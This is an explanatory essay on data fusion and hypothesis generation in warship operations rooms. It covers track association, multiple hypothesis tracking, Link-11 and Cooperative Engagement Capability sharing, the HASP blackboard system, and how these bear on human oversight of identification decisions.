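# Data fusion and hypothesis generation in naval command and control, and the place of human oversight

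## What a warship's operations room does and where data fusion fits

A crew fights its warship from the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information center. The people there build and watch the tactical picture, a shared record of the position, movement and identity of every contact around the ship. A contact is any object the sensors have detected, and many are harmless, such as fishing boats, tankers and airliners. Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is present and what it is doing. The estimate rests on hypotheses, which are proposed explanations of the reports, such as "these two signals come from one ship". Since the 1970s, software has helped crews form and rank these hypotheses, which raises the question of whether human oversight can still catch the software's mistakes before they do harm.

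The US Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an old set of lesson sheets that mentions the F-14 fighter, divides the operations room's work into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. It lists fourteen sources of information, including radar, sonar, radio messages, weather forecasts and the ship's own logs. It uses "processing" to mean sorting and correlating incoming information, which is now called data fusion. People did this by hand for a long time. Operators on Canada's patrol frigates still performed the fusion tasks manually when Chalmers (1998) studied the ships for the country's defence department in *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*.

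### One aircraft, from detection to decision

Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up an unknown aircraft 40 nautical miles away, flying towards the ship at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. The aircraft will reach the ship in five minutes, and the crew must decide what to do well before then.

A radar operator handles a new radar contact first. The operator, or an automatic tracking feature the operator has set up, starts a track, which is the system's running estimate of one object's position and movement, built from successive reports. A track supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of that data. An identification operator checks for a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft and ships answer with a code. Meanwhile, the electronic warfare operator watches for a transmission from the same direction using the ship's ESM (electronic support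 measures), receivers that detect other platforms' radars. If the transmission belongs to a known threat, the electronic warfare supervisor must tell the officer in charge at once.

The air defence officer, whom the Royal Navy calls the air warfare officer, receives these reports. Commander Pete Evans, who captained the British destroyer HMS Diamond against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, told Forces News that the radar detects the target and passes the track to the command system, and the air warfare officers and their team then choose what to engage.

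One officer above them runs the fight for the captain. In the US Navy this is the tactical action officer, whom the captain appoints in writing and usually authorises to release weapons. Canadian frigates have an operations room officer with a similar role. The captain remains responsible for everything but, according to Chalmers, normally hands control to that officer. "Watch officer" is a convenient name for any officer on duty in the room who is responsible for part of the tactical picture or for decisions based on it.

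However, sailors well below the officers in rank make many of the judgements. The BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* reports that the electronic warfare director when 18 drones came in on 9 January 2024 was a 22-year-old leading hand, a junior rank. The US Navy's *Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), which lists the tasks of the sailors at these consoles, gives a similar impression. Junior petty officers verify IFF information, match the ship's tracks with those that other units send, resolve conflicts over a contact's identity and recommend which contacts deserve attention first. A chief petty officer assigns the priorities. So even in 2026 the job includes a lot of checking by people, whatever the software does beforehand.

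Besides firing, the crew can send a helicopter for a closer look at a contact, ask another ship about it, issue a warning, or alter course and see how the contact responds. These alternatives take time, and Chalmers treats the trade-off between learning more and acting while it is still possible as a central difficulty of the job. Even a contact that everyone agrees is a threat may go unengaged because it stays out of range, the rules of engagement forbid engaging it, or the captain would rather not reveal the ship's position.

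### What each source supplies and lacks

Radar gives an object's position, and successive positions give its course and speed. Radar cannot positively identify anything, as Ponsford (2018) points out in *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency. Lower frequencies generally reach further but measure less accurately. Naval radars also have a minimum range, inside which the ship uses cameras instead. Sonar does the same job under water, but is no use for tracking an incoming aircraft. Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo.

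ESM comes closer to identifying the aircraft, because particular types of aircraft and ship carry particular radars. But the receivers usually give only a bearing and an emitter type, not a distance, and they detect nothing from an aircraft that keeps its radar off. The bearing may also be too imprecise to pick out one aircraft among several. At 60 nautical miles, one degree spans about one nautical mile, so an error of a few degrees could cover more than one aircraft.

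Another sheet in the US Navy's *Division Officer Training* explains that an IFF reply can carry an aircraft's type, unit, mission and altitude, and can mark it as friendly military. No reply may mean that the aircraft is hostile, neutral, or friendly with a faulty transponder. A missing reply therefore never establishes that a contact is an enemy, although a reply can support the conclusion that it is a friend. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, and airliners do so through a similar system called ADS-B. The accuracy of these broadcasts depends on the transmitter and whoever set it up.

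Data links bring in tracks from other ships and aircraft, which can extend the picture far beyond the range of the ship's own sensors. Every unit has to report positions from the same reference point, or one aircraft will appear in two places. Intelligence reports add context the ship's sensors cannot supply, such as which forces are in the area and which radars they carry. Chalmers notes that both kinds of outside information tend to arrive later than the ship's own data, and that the delay makes them hard to match to that data. Chalmers concludes that the tactical picture only approximates the real situation, and that several interpretations of the picture may be likely at once.

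### Recognition, identification and threat

Crews make three different judgements about a contact, and these are easily confused. Recognition means determining what type or class of ship or aircraft it is. Standard identification means assigning it an allegiance label. Threat assessment means judging how dangerous it is from its identity, behaviour and likely intent.

What an aircraft is, whose it is and how much danger it poses are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the others. Two opposing countries may fly the same patrol aircraft, so a crew can be certain of the type and still not know whose it is. A hostile aircraft flying home with no weapons left poses little immediate danger. An unrecognised aircraft may need the most urgent attention if it is low, fast and closing.

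On the Canadian frigates, a contact could be labelled pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile, and its label could change more than once as evidence came in. Threat depends on different factors. Chalmers lists whether the contact can detect and track the ship, whether it can attack or help another platform attack, and how well it can defend itself.

Keeping the questions separate matters because each piece of evidence mainly helps answer one of them. An intercepted radar signal is evidence about type, an IFF reply is evidence about allegiance, and a turn towards the ship is evidence about intent and little else. A system that combines all of this into one coloured symbol makes it hard for an officer to see which question has been answered.

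The literature uses these terms less consistently than this. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for the American fusion community, uses "identification" for a finer level of detail than recognition, and "classification" for both a ship's class and its country of origin.

### The JDL levels and the British four functions

That glossary came from a panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US committee that oversaw defence research. In the late 1980s the panel drew up the JDL data fusion model, which became the standard way to describe the field. It divides fusion work into numbered levels. In White's definitions, Level 1 produces the position and identity of individual objects, Level 2 the relationships among them, and Level 3 an estimate of the enemy's lethality and intent. Level 4 monitors the fusion process and adjusts it, for instance by redirecting a sensor.

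A 1999 revision added a Level 0 for raw signals. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* records that Level 3, originally threat assessment, became the broader "impact assessment".

The British had their own division. Jenkins and Kennedy (1990), in *SANDERLING Final Report*, a study that planned research for the Admiralty Research Establishment, split naval command and control into data fusion, situation assessment, resource allocation and planning. The two schemes line up only roughly:

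| JDL level | Applied to the unknown aircraft | Nearest British function |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signals | Sorting received pulses into one radar's transmission | Data fusion |
| 1, objects | Estimating its position, speed and type | Data fusion |
| 2, situation | Working out that it is passing target data to a ship | Situation assessment |
| 3, impact | Predicting what it could do to the ship, and when | Situation assessment |
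| 4, process | Directing a sensor to look at it more often | Resource allocation, in part |
| No level | Assigning a missile to it | Resource allocation |
| No level | Choosing a route that avoids the next one | Planning |

The schemes differ mainly in where they stop. "Data fusion" in the British sense covers little more than the bottom of the JDL model, while the four functions together also cover how the ship responds to the picture. The wider scheme is more useful for oversight because a wrong identification causes harm when someone acts on it.

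Neither scheme has an obvious place for the watch officer. Chalmers complained that the human role in the JDL model was "not evident or even defined", and that nothing in the model tied the processing to the decisions it was meant to support. In the early 2000s, Blasch and Plano proposed a Level 5, "user refinement", to cover how people interact with and control the fusion process. The proposal had a mixed reception. In *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (2004), Llinas, Bowman and colleagues left it out, saying it was not yet in common use.

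ISIF (2024), the society for the field, has since published a retrospective by five of the model's developers and revisers, including Blasch. They classify Level 5 as management of the process rather than fusion proper, and add that people can perform any function in the model. That seems the better view, because an officer who notices that two radar reports belong to different aircraft is doing Level 1 work. A diagram that puts the human at the top level hides this.

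The retrospective also warns against reading the level numbers as a sequence. Information can flow in any direction between levels, and a machine-learning method may infer a situation straight from sensor measurements without first identifying each object. Passmore's *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes in use at the same time, and "Level 2" can mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion depending on the scheme.

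### Why the sea is hard

A warship tracks far fewer objects than some other defence systems. Jenkins and Kennedy compared naval command with defence against theatre ballistic missiles, where planners expected up to 80,000 objects, including decoys, in a scenario that might last only 400 seconds. They still judged naval command to be more complex tactically. Interpreting contacts at sea is harder than handling the number of them.

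The operations room's work is harder near a coast. Echoes from the land clutter the radar, and the sea and sky are full of freighters, fishing boats and commercial flights, any of which may pass close to a real attacker. Shore-based weapons can strike with little or no warning. Chalmers describes how a crew risks a missile hit if it hesitates and risks doing something terrible if it reacts quickly to an apparent threat. The US Navy experienced both outcomes when missiles struck the frigate Stark in 1987 and the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. The two incidents were a major motivation for later research.

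The pace is also uneven. Each of Diamond's engagements lasted seconds and followed many tense hours on watch, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond recognised by US Navy* (2025). In a scenario by US Navy officers Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), a strike group loses its protected satellite voice circuits just before a destroyer detects an enemy airborne radar. Seconds later, an intelligence warning of a missile launch arrives. The force may then have only minutes to respond, and its staff must first work out whether the enemy has found one ship or all of them.

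### What human oversight requires

Human oversight here means that a person can understand, check, correct and stop what the system concludes or does, in time for it to matter. Suppose the software has labelled the unknown aircraft "suspect". An officer can understand the label if the display shows what produced it, say a missing IFF reply and an ESM bearing that roughly fits. To check it, the officer needs evidence that does not depend on the software's own conclusion, such as the original bearing or another ship's report. To correct it, the officer must be able to change the label, or separate two reports that the software wrongly joined, and have the rest of the picture update to match. The officer must also be able to stop any action the label has triggered before it becomes irreversible.

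A system can offer one of these without the others. Chalmers imagined future software that would assign weapons "under human veto", but a veto alone provides only the last ability. An officer who can reject a proposal without being able to see the reasons for it is guessing. Chalmers also worried that people would have to make very fast decisions with a limited understanding of the situation, and be accountable for them afterwards. Drawing on earlier work on trust in machines, he proposed calibration as the remedy, meaning that operators should neither overrate nor underrate what an aid can do.

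Time limits all four abilities. In missile defence, Jenkins and Kennedy expected users to assess the system's conclusions and approve its responses, but thought that much of the low-level decision-making would be too time-critical for anyone to intervene. A ship's crew usually has longer. It has five minutes when the aircraft is 40 miles away, and any time the software or the crew spends reaching a first label reduces the time left to question that label.

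## Joining sensor reports into tracks

Every label in the tactical picture is attached to a track. If the software adds another aircraft's reports to the unknown aircraft's track, the label "suspect" may end up on the wrong aircraft, and an officer who sees only the label cannot detect the mistake. Many errors in data fusion therefore begin with association, the step of deciding which reports belong to the same object.

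Sailors used to join radar reports into tracks by eye, judging which earlier echo each new one continued. During the Vietnam War, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a long-standing developer of US Navy air defence systems, put instruments on destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin to find out how well operators did this. Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005) recall in *Detection Systems Information Fusion* that operators could handle only a limited number of targets at once, and that this finding led APL to develop automatic trackers in the 1970s.

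### The tracking cycle

An automatic tracker repeats the same steps on each sweep of the radar. It first predicts where a target will be at the next sweep. The unknown aircraft in the earlier example is 40 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots. If the radar turns once every five seconds, the aircraft covers two thirds of a nautical mile between sweeps, so the next echo should come from about 39.3 nautical miles away.

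The prediction is never exact, because the earlier measurements contained errors and the aircraft may have turned. The tracker therefore sets a gate, a region around the prediction, and considers only the reports inside it for that track. The gate must be wide enough to keep the aircraft when it manoeuvres, but widening it also lets in more clutter and reports from other aircraft.

The tracker then scores each report inside the gate. Plain distance would be a poor score, since a miss of half a mile means a lot from an accurate radar and little from a crude one. Trackers use a statistical distance, d, which compares the miss with the expected error:

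d² = (z − Hx)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − Hx)

Here z is the report, which contains the sensor's measurements, such as range and bearing. The track's predicted state, usually position and velocity, is x, and H converts that state into the measurements the sensor should have made. The difference, z − Hx, is the miss. S is the covariance matrix of the miss, a table of how large its errors tend to be and how they vary together, including errors from both the prediction and the sensor. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, amounts to dividing by the expected error. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number.

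With only one measurement, d is the size of the difference between the measured and predicted values, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the expected error in range is 0.1 miles, an echo at 39.2 miles is about 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction, and one at 38.9 miles is about 4.3 away. A gate of three standard deviations admits the echo at 39.2 miles and excludes the other.

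Most trackers turn the distance into a likelihood by using a normal distribution, or bell curve, for the errors, so the likelihood falls off as exp(−d²/2). Chong, Mori and Reid give the full expression in a review for ISIF's *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion* (2019). It also accounts for the chance that the sensor misses the object, and it scales the curve down as S grows. Without that scaling, too many reports would be assigned to a very uncertain track, because even distant reports are statistically close to it.

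The tracker next assigns reports to tracks. The simplest rule gives each track its nearest report, while better rules minimise the total distance across all pairings. The tracker then updates each track, usually with a Kalman filter, which moves the estimate from the prediction towards the report. The estimate moves further when the report is more reliable than the prediction.

A report that matches no track could come from a new object or a false echo, so the tracker normally waits for further echoes that fit before it shows a new track. When a track stops receiving reports, the tracker extends it along its last course for a while and then drops it. People can sometimes do better during such a gap. Bath and colleagues point out that operators of airborne radars often know what a particular target is likely to do next, information that an automatic tracker generally lacks.

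When to start a track matters a great deal, because most of what a radar receives is not an aircraft. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes a processor that APL built for the Navy's SPS-48C radar. In a typical cluttered scene, it reduced 20 million samples per turn of the antenna to 4,000 raw detections and finally to 140 track updates. Before the processor was introduced, operators often turned down the radar's sensitivity to suppress false tracks, and exercises showed that some threatening aircraft and missiles then went undetected. With the processor, the number of false tracks held steady at one, even among 300 or more tracks.

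Computing time also limits how reports can be joined into tracks. Shahbazian, Baril and Duquet (1999), in *Optimization of the Multi-Source Data Fusion System*, timed a prototype for Canada's patrol frigates on simulated data. With 200 targets instead of 50, the program ran its gating test twelve times as often, because each extra aircraft adds both reports and tracks to compare them with. A 100-second scenario with 200 targets took 272 seconds to process, so on a real ship the picture would have fallen steadily further behind events. A first round of rewriting the program cut the processing time to 85 seconds.

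### Two bearings and two aircraft

Committing to the nearest match works well when aircraft are far apart and the sensor is accurate. ESM bearings often offer neither condition.

Suppose the radar is tracking two aircraft, A on a bearing of 040 degrees and B on 046. The ESM receivers pick up a transmission from 042, with a measurement error that has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Assume that exactly one of the two aircraft is transmitting, that each was equally likely beforehand, and that the errors in the radar tracks' bearings are negligible.

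The bearing is one standard deviation from A and two from B. The likelihoods are in the proportion exp(−1/2) to exp(−4/2), or 0.607 to 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. A second bearing from the same emitter then comes in at 045, while the tracks have not moved:

| Evidence | Standard deviations from A | Standard deviations from B | Probability for A | Probability for B |
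|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing 042 alone | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Bearing 045 alone | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both bearings | | | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The first bearing favours A by about 4.5 to 1 and the second favours B by about 20 to 1. Together they favour B by about 4.5 to 1.

A tracker that committed after the first bearing would already have attached the emitter to A. If the emitter is an attack aircraft's radar, A is now identified as an attack aircraft. Software that treats the match as settled will test the new bearing only against A, where d² is 6.25. A gate that admits 99 per cent of genuine reports extends to 6.63, so the bearing passes. Two intercepts now appear to support A's wrong identity, and the display shows no sign of a problem.

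Software that assigns each bearing separately gives the second bearing to B. The track records then show both aircraft carrying an emitter that only one of them has, unless the program also goes back and removes the emitter from A. An operator could at least notice this duplication.

The first decision was reasonable because A was the better match on the evidence at the time, but discarding the 0.18 was a mistake.

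### Weighting several matches

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, proposed updating a track with all the reports in its gate, each weighted by the probability that it came from the target, instead of choosing one. Joint probabilistic data association extends this to several tracks, calculating their weights together so that the same report cannot count fully towards two tracks.

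Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang (2009), in *The probabilistic data association filter*, call this a soft decision, as opposed to the hard decision of picking the single best match. Soft decisions work better in a cluttered picture. Kirubarajan and Bar-Shalom, in *Probabilistic data association techniques for target tracking in clutter*, note that most hard-decision methods begin to fail as false alarms increase or when the target is difficult to detect.

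The joint method has trouble when two real aircraft fly close together. *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence* (Blom and Bloem, 2000) reports that it is very effective against clutter and missed detections, but prone to pulling neighbouring tracks together. In the example above, suppose the report at 042 were a radar echo that could move the tracks, and that each track moved by half of its weighted miss. A would shift 0.82 degrees towards the report, and B would shift 0.36 degrees towards it from the other side. The gap between them would shrink from 6 degrees to 4.8, although neither aircraft had moved. If this keeps happening, the operator sees the two symbols drift together and cannot tell which aircraft is which when they separate.

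### Keeping rival hypotheses

In 1979, Donald Reid, an engineer at Lockheed, took a different approach called multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps several complete explanations of the reports until later evidence can distinguish between them. In the interview *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong and Reid, 2024), Reid recalls describing the idea to Bar-Shalom, who called it reasonable. Reid wrote only enough code to produce the figures in his 1979 paper.

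The method suited naval surveillance at the time. According to the ISIF review, ocean surveillance systems in the 1970s received too few contact reports to tell which belonged together from position and movement alone. It made sense to delay the decision until a report arrived with a distinguishing feature. In the two-bearing example, the tracker would keep "A is transmitting" at 0.82 and "B is transmitting" at 0.18, and the second bearing would swap the two figures without anyone having to undo an earlier decision.

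The drawback is that the number of hypotheses grows quickly. That example had only two because it assumed exactly one emitter, on A or B. Without that assumption, a single report produces four hypotheses: it could come from A, from B or from an object not yet tracked, or it could be a false alarm. The next report splits each of these into four branches, or five if the hypothesis already includes a new object. Two reports produce 17 hypotheses, three produce 77 and four produce 372, and a real radar delivers hundreds of reports on every sweep.

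Every practical version eliminates most hypotheses by deleting improbable ones and merging those whose tracks are nearly the same. It also divides the picture into clusters that share no reports. Two clusters with 17 hypotheses each need 34 in total if treated separately, but 289 if treated together. Later versions build a tree of possible tracks and look for the best combination only when they need one. They commonly use N-scan pruning, which deletes any branch that disagrees with the best current hypothesis about assignments more than N sweeps old.

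Pruning brings back some of the risk of committing early. In *Upstream Data Fusion*, Newman and Mitzel (2013) explain that their system deletes unlikely hypotheses, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a tracker short of memory deleted every hypothesis below 0.2 after the first bearing. "B is transmitting" would disappear, A's probability would rise from 0.82 to 1, and the second bearing could not bring B back. A high probability on the screen therefore means only that a hypothesis is likely compared with the others the software kept. Once N-scan pruning has settled a match, an officer who finds new evidence about it also has to correct the picture by hand.

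Standard multiple hypothesis tracking also assumes that each report comes from one object and that each object gives at most one report per sweep. This assumption can fail at sea when two aircraft flying in close formation return a single echo. The tracker then has to treat one of them as missing, unless its designers have allowed for merged echoes.

Displaying the result is also difficult. Most displays have room for only one picture, and when the leading hypothesis changes, symbols can jump or swap numbers. According to the ISIF review, researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to the algorithms. *Developing a Real-Time Track Display That Operators Do Not Hate* (Crouse, Willett and Bar-Shalom, 2011) describes a method that reduced both the jumps and the swaps by choosing the displayed positions to minimise a measure of error across the whole set of targets.

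Newman and Mitzel worried that near-identical hypotheses would confuse users and make them lose confidence in the system, so their system merges such hypotheses into groups before reporting them. Merging is sensible when the hypotheses differ by a few hundred yards, but it would be a mistake in the two-bearing example, where both hypotheses give the same positions and differ only in which aircraft carries the attack radar. Mitzel's *Use of Multiple Sensors in Wide-Area Correlation/Tracking of Ships* describes an older ship-tracking program that reported the most likely hypotheses with their probabilities. This seems the better choice for matches that affect identity.

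IEEE AESS's *Identity Management in Multi-Target Tracking*, the summary of a talk, describes more recent methods that may help. They combine multiple hypothesis tracking with soft association and a "risk-sensitive" measure of performance. With such a measure, a tracker could penalize a wrong identity more heavily than a small error in position.

### Duplicate, merged and swapped tracks

A duplicate track appears when the software fails to join two sets of reports about one aircraft. The opposite error is to merge reports about two aircraft into one track. *Battle Group Gridlock Demonstration*, a 1981 APL article by Miller and David, explains that in a group of ships, duplicates waste the operators' time and can lead the ships to fire too many weapons at one target, while a merged track can lead them to fire too few at the two aircraft it represents.

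A track swap is probably the hardest tracking error to notice. When two aircraft cross, the echoes from both may fall inside both gates, and the tracker can continue each aircraft's track with the other's echoes. The display still shows the right number of aircraft in the right places, moving smoothly, but the labels are wrong, and a friendly aircraft may be shown with a hostile one's history.

Sensor misalignment makes all of these errors more likely. A sensor's north reference may be slightly off, or its ship's recorded position may be slightly wrong. Lee and colleagues write that in the 1980s ships and aircraft could fix their positions only to within a few miles. Misalignment errors do not average out, because every report from the sensor contains the same one. They can also badly distort a statistical tracker's results. If the ESM receivers in the example read three degrees too high,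 the true bearings were 039 and 042. The evidence then favours A by about 1,800 to 1, whereas the uncorrected bearings favoured B. More bearings from the same misaligned receivers would have raised the probability that the software assigned to the wrong answer.

Navies correct for this with gridlock, which compares the positions that two units report for the same targets and calculates the adjustment that lines them up. In the process Miller and David set out to replace, crews calculated the corrections only every 30 to 45 minutes, or when someone noticed a large error. Operators could see the corrections but could not tell whether they were right.

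Miller and David also recorded aircraft with two radars about 35 nautical miles apart near Washington. They knew both sites' positions precisely, yet the radars' tracks did not line up, and the error in bearing changed with direction. The fleet's method could not remove this error because it corrected only for constant errors. A version with seven corrections brought the differences between the tracks close to the radars' ordinary measurement noise. The system they proposed would update its corrections continuously and show the operator how well the tracks were aligned.

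Each of these errors looks different on the display:

| Error | What the operator sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate track | Two symbols close together on the same course, much like a pair of aircraft | Whether any one sensor detects both |
| Merged tracks | One symbol, which may jump from side to side | The original echoes, or a sensor that can separate them |
| Swapped tracks | Two ordinary symbols carrying each other's labels | A new IFF reply or ESM bearing after the crossing |
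| ESM bearing on the wrong track | A confident emitter label | The original bearings and their expected error |
| Misaligned sensor | Many pairs of symbols, offset in a similar way | A target whose position the crew knows independently |
| Change of leading hypothesis | A symbol that jumps or changes number | The rival hypothesis and its probability |

The tracker has already used most of the evidence in the right-hand column and no longer uses it. An operator can check a match only if the system keeps the original reports and makes them easy to call up.

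### Sharing tracks and sharing measurements

Joining reports into tracks becomes harder when several ships build a shared picture. The older method is to exchange finished tracks over a data link. On Link-11, which the US Navy introduced in the early 1960s, the ship with the best track of an aircraft reports it to the other ships. Each receiving ship must then decide whether that track matches one of its own.

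Thomas and Turpen (2013), in *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms*, point out that matching tracks differs from matching measurements because the receiving ship gets only the sender's estimates. It therefore cannot check a track for a measurement that was wrongly assigned to it. The ISIF review explains that sending several hypotheses takes more bandwidth than sending the measurements themselves, so nearly all practical systems of this type send only one. A match that one ship rated at 0.82 can therefore reach another ship with no indication that it was uncertain.

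Fusion software can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose another ship had used the 042 bearing in its own track and sent that track back. If the software treated that track as new evidence, it would raise A's probability from 0.82 to 0.95, although nobody had observed anything new.

Link-11 also had a weakness in how it chose the best track. Its quality scores depended on how often a radar updated the track and who had found the aircraft first, but not on the radar's accuracy. When cruisers with the much more accurate Aegis radar joined the fleet in 1983, the rules often kept them from reporting aircraft that an older ship had detected first. In response, the Navy added a setting to cap the other ships' scores. APL developed a matching program that, according to Lee and colleagues, achieved at least 98 per cent correct matches and under 1 per cent false ones. If that rate holds for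 each track, a picture of 200 shared aircraft could still contain four unmatched pairs. Such faults persisted after Link-11, and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg encountered them in 2024.

The Cooperative Engagement Capability, which the US Navy fielded in 1998, shares measurements rather than tracks. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account by APL, which conceived the system, each ship sends its unfiltered radar measurements and IFF responses to all the others. Every ship runs the same software on the combined data and weights each measurement by its accuracy. This produces one composite track per aircraft, with the same track number on every ship. If one ship's radar loses the aircraft, the track continues using the other ships' measurements. A ship can also fire at an aircraft that its own radar has never detected.

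In 1994, the Navy tested the system on five ships in the crowded air traffic off Virginia, with heavy jamming in some scenarios. APL, which ran the tests, reported that all the ships built identical pictures and kept track of aircraft behind the jamming, because other ships viewed them from different directions. Bath and colleagues, also at APL, later called the pictures "nearly identical", since delays and limited bandwidth leave small differences.

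Sharing measurements requires a far faster network than a traditional data link, and the early shipboard equipment weighed about 9,000 pounds. It still depends on gridlock, the alignment of the ships' coordinate frames. False tracks also spread from ship to ship, and a rate that one ship could tolerate was often too high for the whole network, so the designers had to add more filtering.

The system helped human oversight by letting operators at most consoles call up a track's history and see which sensors were contributing to it, information they would need to question a match. But oversight would be harder when a ship fired on another ship's data, which the 1995 account describes as "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning they would hardly notice it was happening.

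The common picture also removes a check that crews might think they have. When two ships track an aircraft separately and agree, each has some reason to trust the other's track, but ships running the same software on the same measurements will agree even if the match is wrong. Link-11 has a similar problem, because a track on ten ships' screens may come from a single radar. In both cases, an officer who asks another ship for confirmation needs to know which sensor its answer came from.

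## How rule-based blackboard systems build a hypothesis

An automatic tracker joins reports by comparing numbers, such as an echo's measured and predicted positions. People who interpret sonar also use knowledge that does not fit into a distance formula. They know which machinery a class of ship carries, where the shipping lanes run, and that a ship they heard five minutes ago has not vanished. In the 1970s, researchers began writing this kind of knowledge as rules, so that a program could use it to build a hypothesis about which ships were making a set of sounds.

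The US ocean surveillance program HASP is an early example. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds US defence research, asked for it because conventional statistical processing of the Navy's underwater listening data seemed to need an impractical amount of computing. Stanford University and Systems Control Technology, a company with military experience, began work in 1972. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982), written by HASP's builders, describes the program and its successor, SIAP, which ran until early 1980. The paper compares the task to eavesdropping on an embassy party through microphones hidden near the bar, where everyone talks at once and the most interesting guests whisper.

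### A shared blackboard

The team spent much of the first year learning which methods would not work. They had hoped to reuse the method of DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of molecules by systematically generating possible structures and eliminating those that did not fit. But there was no practical way to generate every possible arrangement of ships.

They found a better model in Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon University. Nii (1986), in *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, calls it the first blackboard system. A blackboard is a shared data structure on which separate rule modules, called knowledge sources, post and revise parts of a hypothesis. They work like specialists around a real blackboard, each contributing when the work so far allows it. Knowledge sources need a common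 vocabulary. *Blackboard Systems*, an article in *AI Expert* magazine, warns that if only a few of them share a private jargon, the others are harder to apply to what those few write.

*The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems* (Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1989) reports that researchers in the field who met in 1987 agreed that a blackboard system also needs a way to choose which knowledge source to run next, and that this choice should draw on knowledge about the problem. Researchers call this style of control "opportunistic" because the program can take whichever step looks most useful at the time. Most signal-processing programs, by contrast, were pipelines that ran the same steps in the same order.

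### From a tone to a ship

A ship's propellers, shafts and engines produce steady tones. Analysts look for these tones on a sonogram, which plots sound energy by frequency and time and shows a persistent tone as a vertical line. One piece of machinery often produces several lines, one at its fundamental frequency and others at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics.

If only one ship is present, a program can compare its lines with a library of known ships. This is harder when several ships lie in the same direction, when sound from one ship arrives from several directions at once, or when part of the sound fades out. Skilled analysts separate the ships and classify them at the same time. A guess about a ship's class helps them decide which lines belong to it, and the grouped lines help them improve the guess. According to Nii and colleagues, HASP and SIAP were the only machine-aided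 classifiers of the time that worked this way.

The hypothesis has five levels. The right-hand column below follows one new tone through an example that Nii and colleagues print, in which flower names stand for classes of ship:

| Level | What an entry describes | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | A tone in one five-minute batch of data | A segment that fits no earlier line |
| Line | Segments that continue the same tone | Line-25 |
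| Harmonic set | Lines at related frequencies | Harmonic-5, with a fundamental of 162.4 |
| Source | One noisy part of a ship | Source-5, perhaps the shaft of a Cherry-class ship |
| Vessel | A ship's class, position, course, speed and destination | Vessel-1, perhaps of the Cherry class |

People picked out the line segments and described them, and HASP started from their descriptions, never from raw sound. SIAP automated the work people had done.

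Each knowledge source consists of if-then rules, and most of them move information from one level to the next. Under one rule, if a new segment resembles an earlier line whose source disappeared less than 30 minutes ago, the program attaches the segment to that line and concludes, with a confidence of 0.5, that it has picked up the same source again. Under another, it concludes with a confidence of 0.6 that two matching harmonic sets on different listening channels come from the same source. Human experts supplied these figures, and the main expert was John Miller, a recently retired officer.

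When a knowledge source draws a conclusion, it links the entries involved. Links can run upwards, as when a harmonic set supports the existence of a propeller, or downwards, as when a ship's supposed class implies a tone not yet detected. Nii and colleagues call the whole network the "current best hypothesis". An operator can ask for the data and rules behind any part of it, which is more than a tracker offers once it has merged a report into a position estimate.

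### Choosing the next step

HASP treats every new piece of data, and every change to the hypothesis, as an event. It works through the events in cycles:

1. It checks a list of tasks scheduled for the current time, such as looking again at a tone that takes hours to develop.
2. It checks whether any new event supplies evidence that an earlier rule asked for.
3. It picks a change to work on and runs the knowledge sources that apply to it. Their conclusions become new events.
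4. It repeats this until no events remain.

Control rules, which are separate from the rules about ships, decide the order in which the system works. When several knowledge sources could handle an event, the program chooses the most specialised, on the assumption that specialised rules are more accurate. When it is waiting for several pieces of evidence, it starts with those that matter most to the hypothesis. A strategy module decides which part of the picture to work on, such as the part with the least ambiguity.

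HASP reached most of its conclusions by working upwards from the data. Working downwards from a suspected class takes less computing, because the program looks only for particular tones, and it suits faint signals. But Nii and colleagues warn that working downwards is prone to "finding what is being looked for", and they advise designers to pair it with strong checks.

### The Vessel-1 example

The example shows the hypothesis at 04:55 on the second day. Vessel-1 has one sound source, Source-1, which the program built from four lines. A new segment then arrives that matches no recorded line, so the program creates Line-25, Harmonic-5 and Source-5 from it.

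A knowledge source called the Ratio Finder compares the two sources and finds that their frequencies may be in a known mechanical ratio. Parts that are mechanically connected turn at fixed relative speeds, so the ratio suggests that both sounds come from the same ship. The program therefore assigns Source-5 to Vessel-1 and records a weight of 0.5 for the match. It then revises its estimates of what each source is and what class of ship would carry both:

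| Class | Weight for Vessel-1 | Weights listed for Source-1 | Weights listed for Source-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 8.4 | Propeller 5.5, shaft 2.5 | Shaft 6.0 |
| Iris | 6.9 | None | Propeller 5.0 |
| Tulip | 6.2 | None | Propeller 2.0 |
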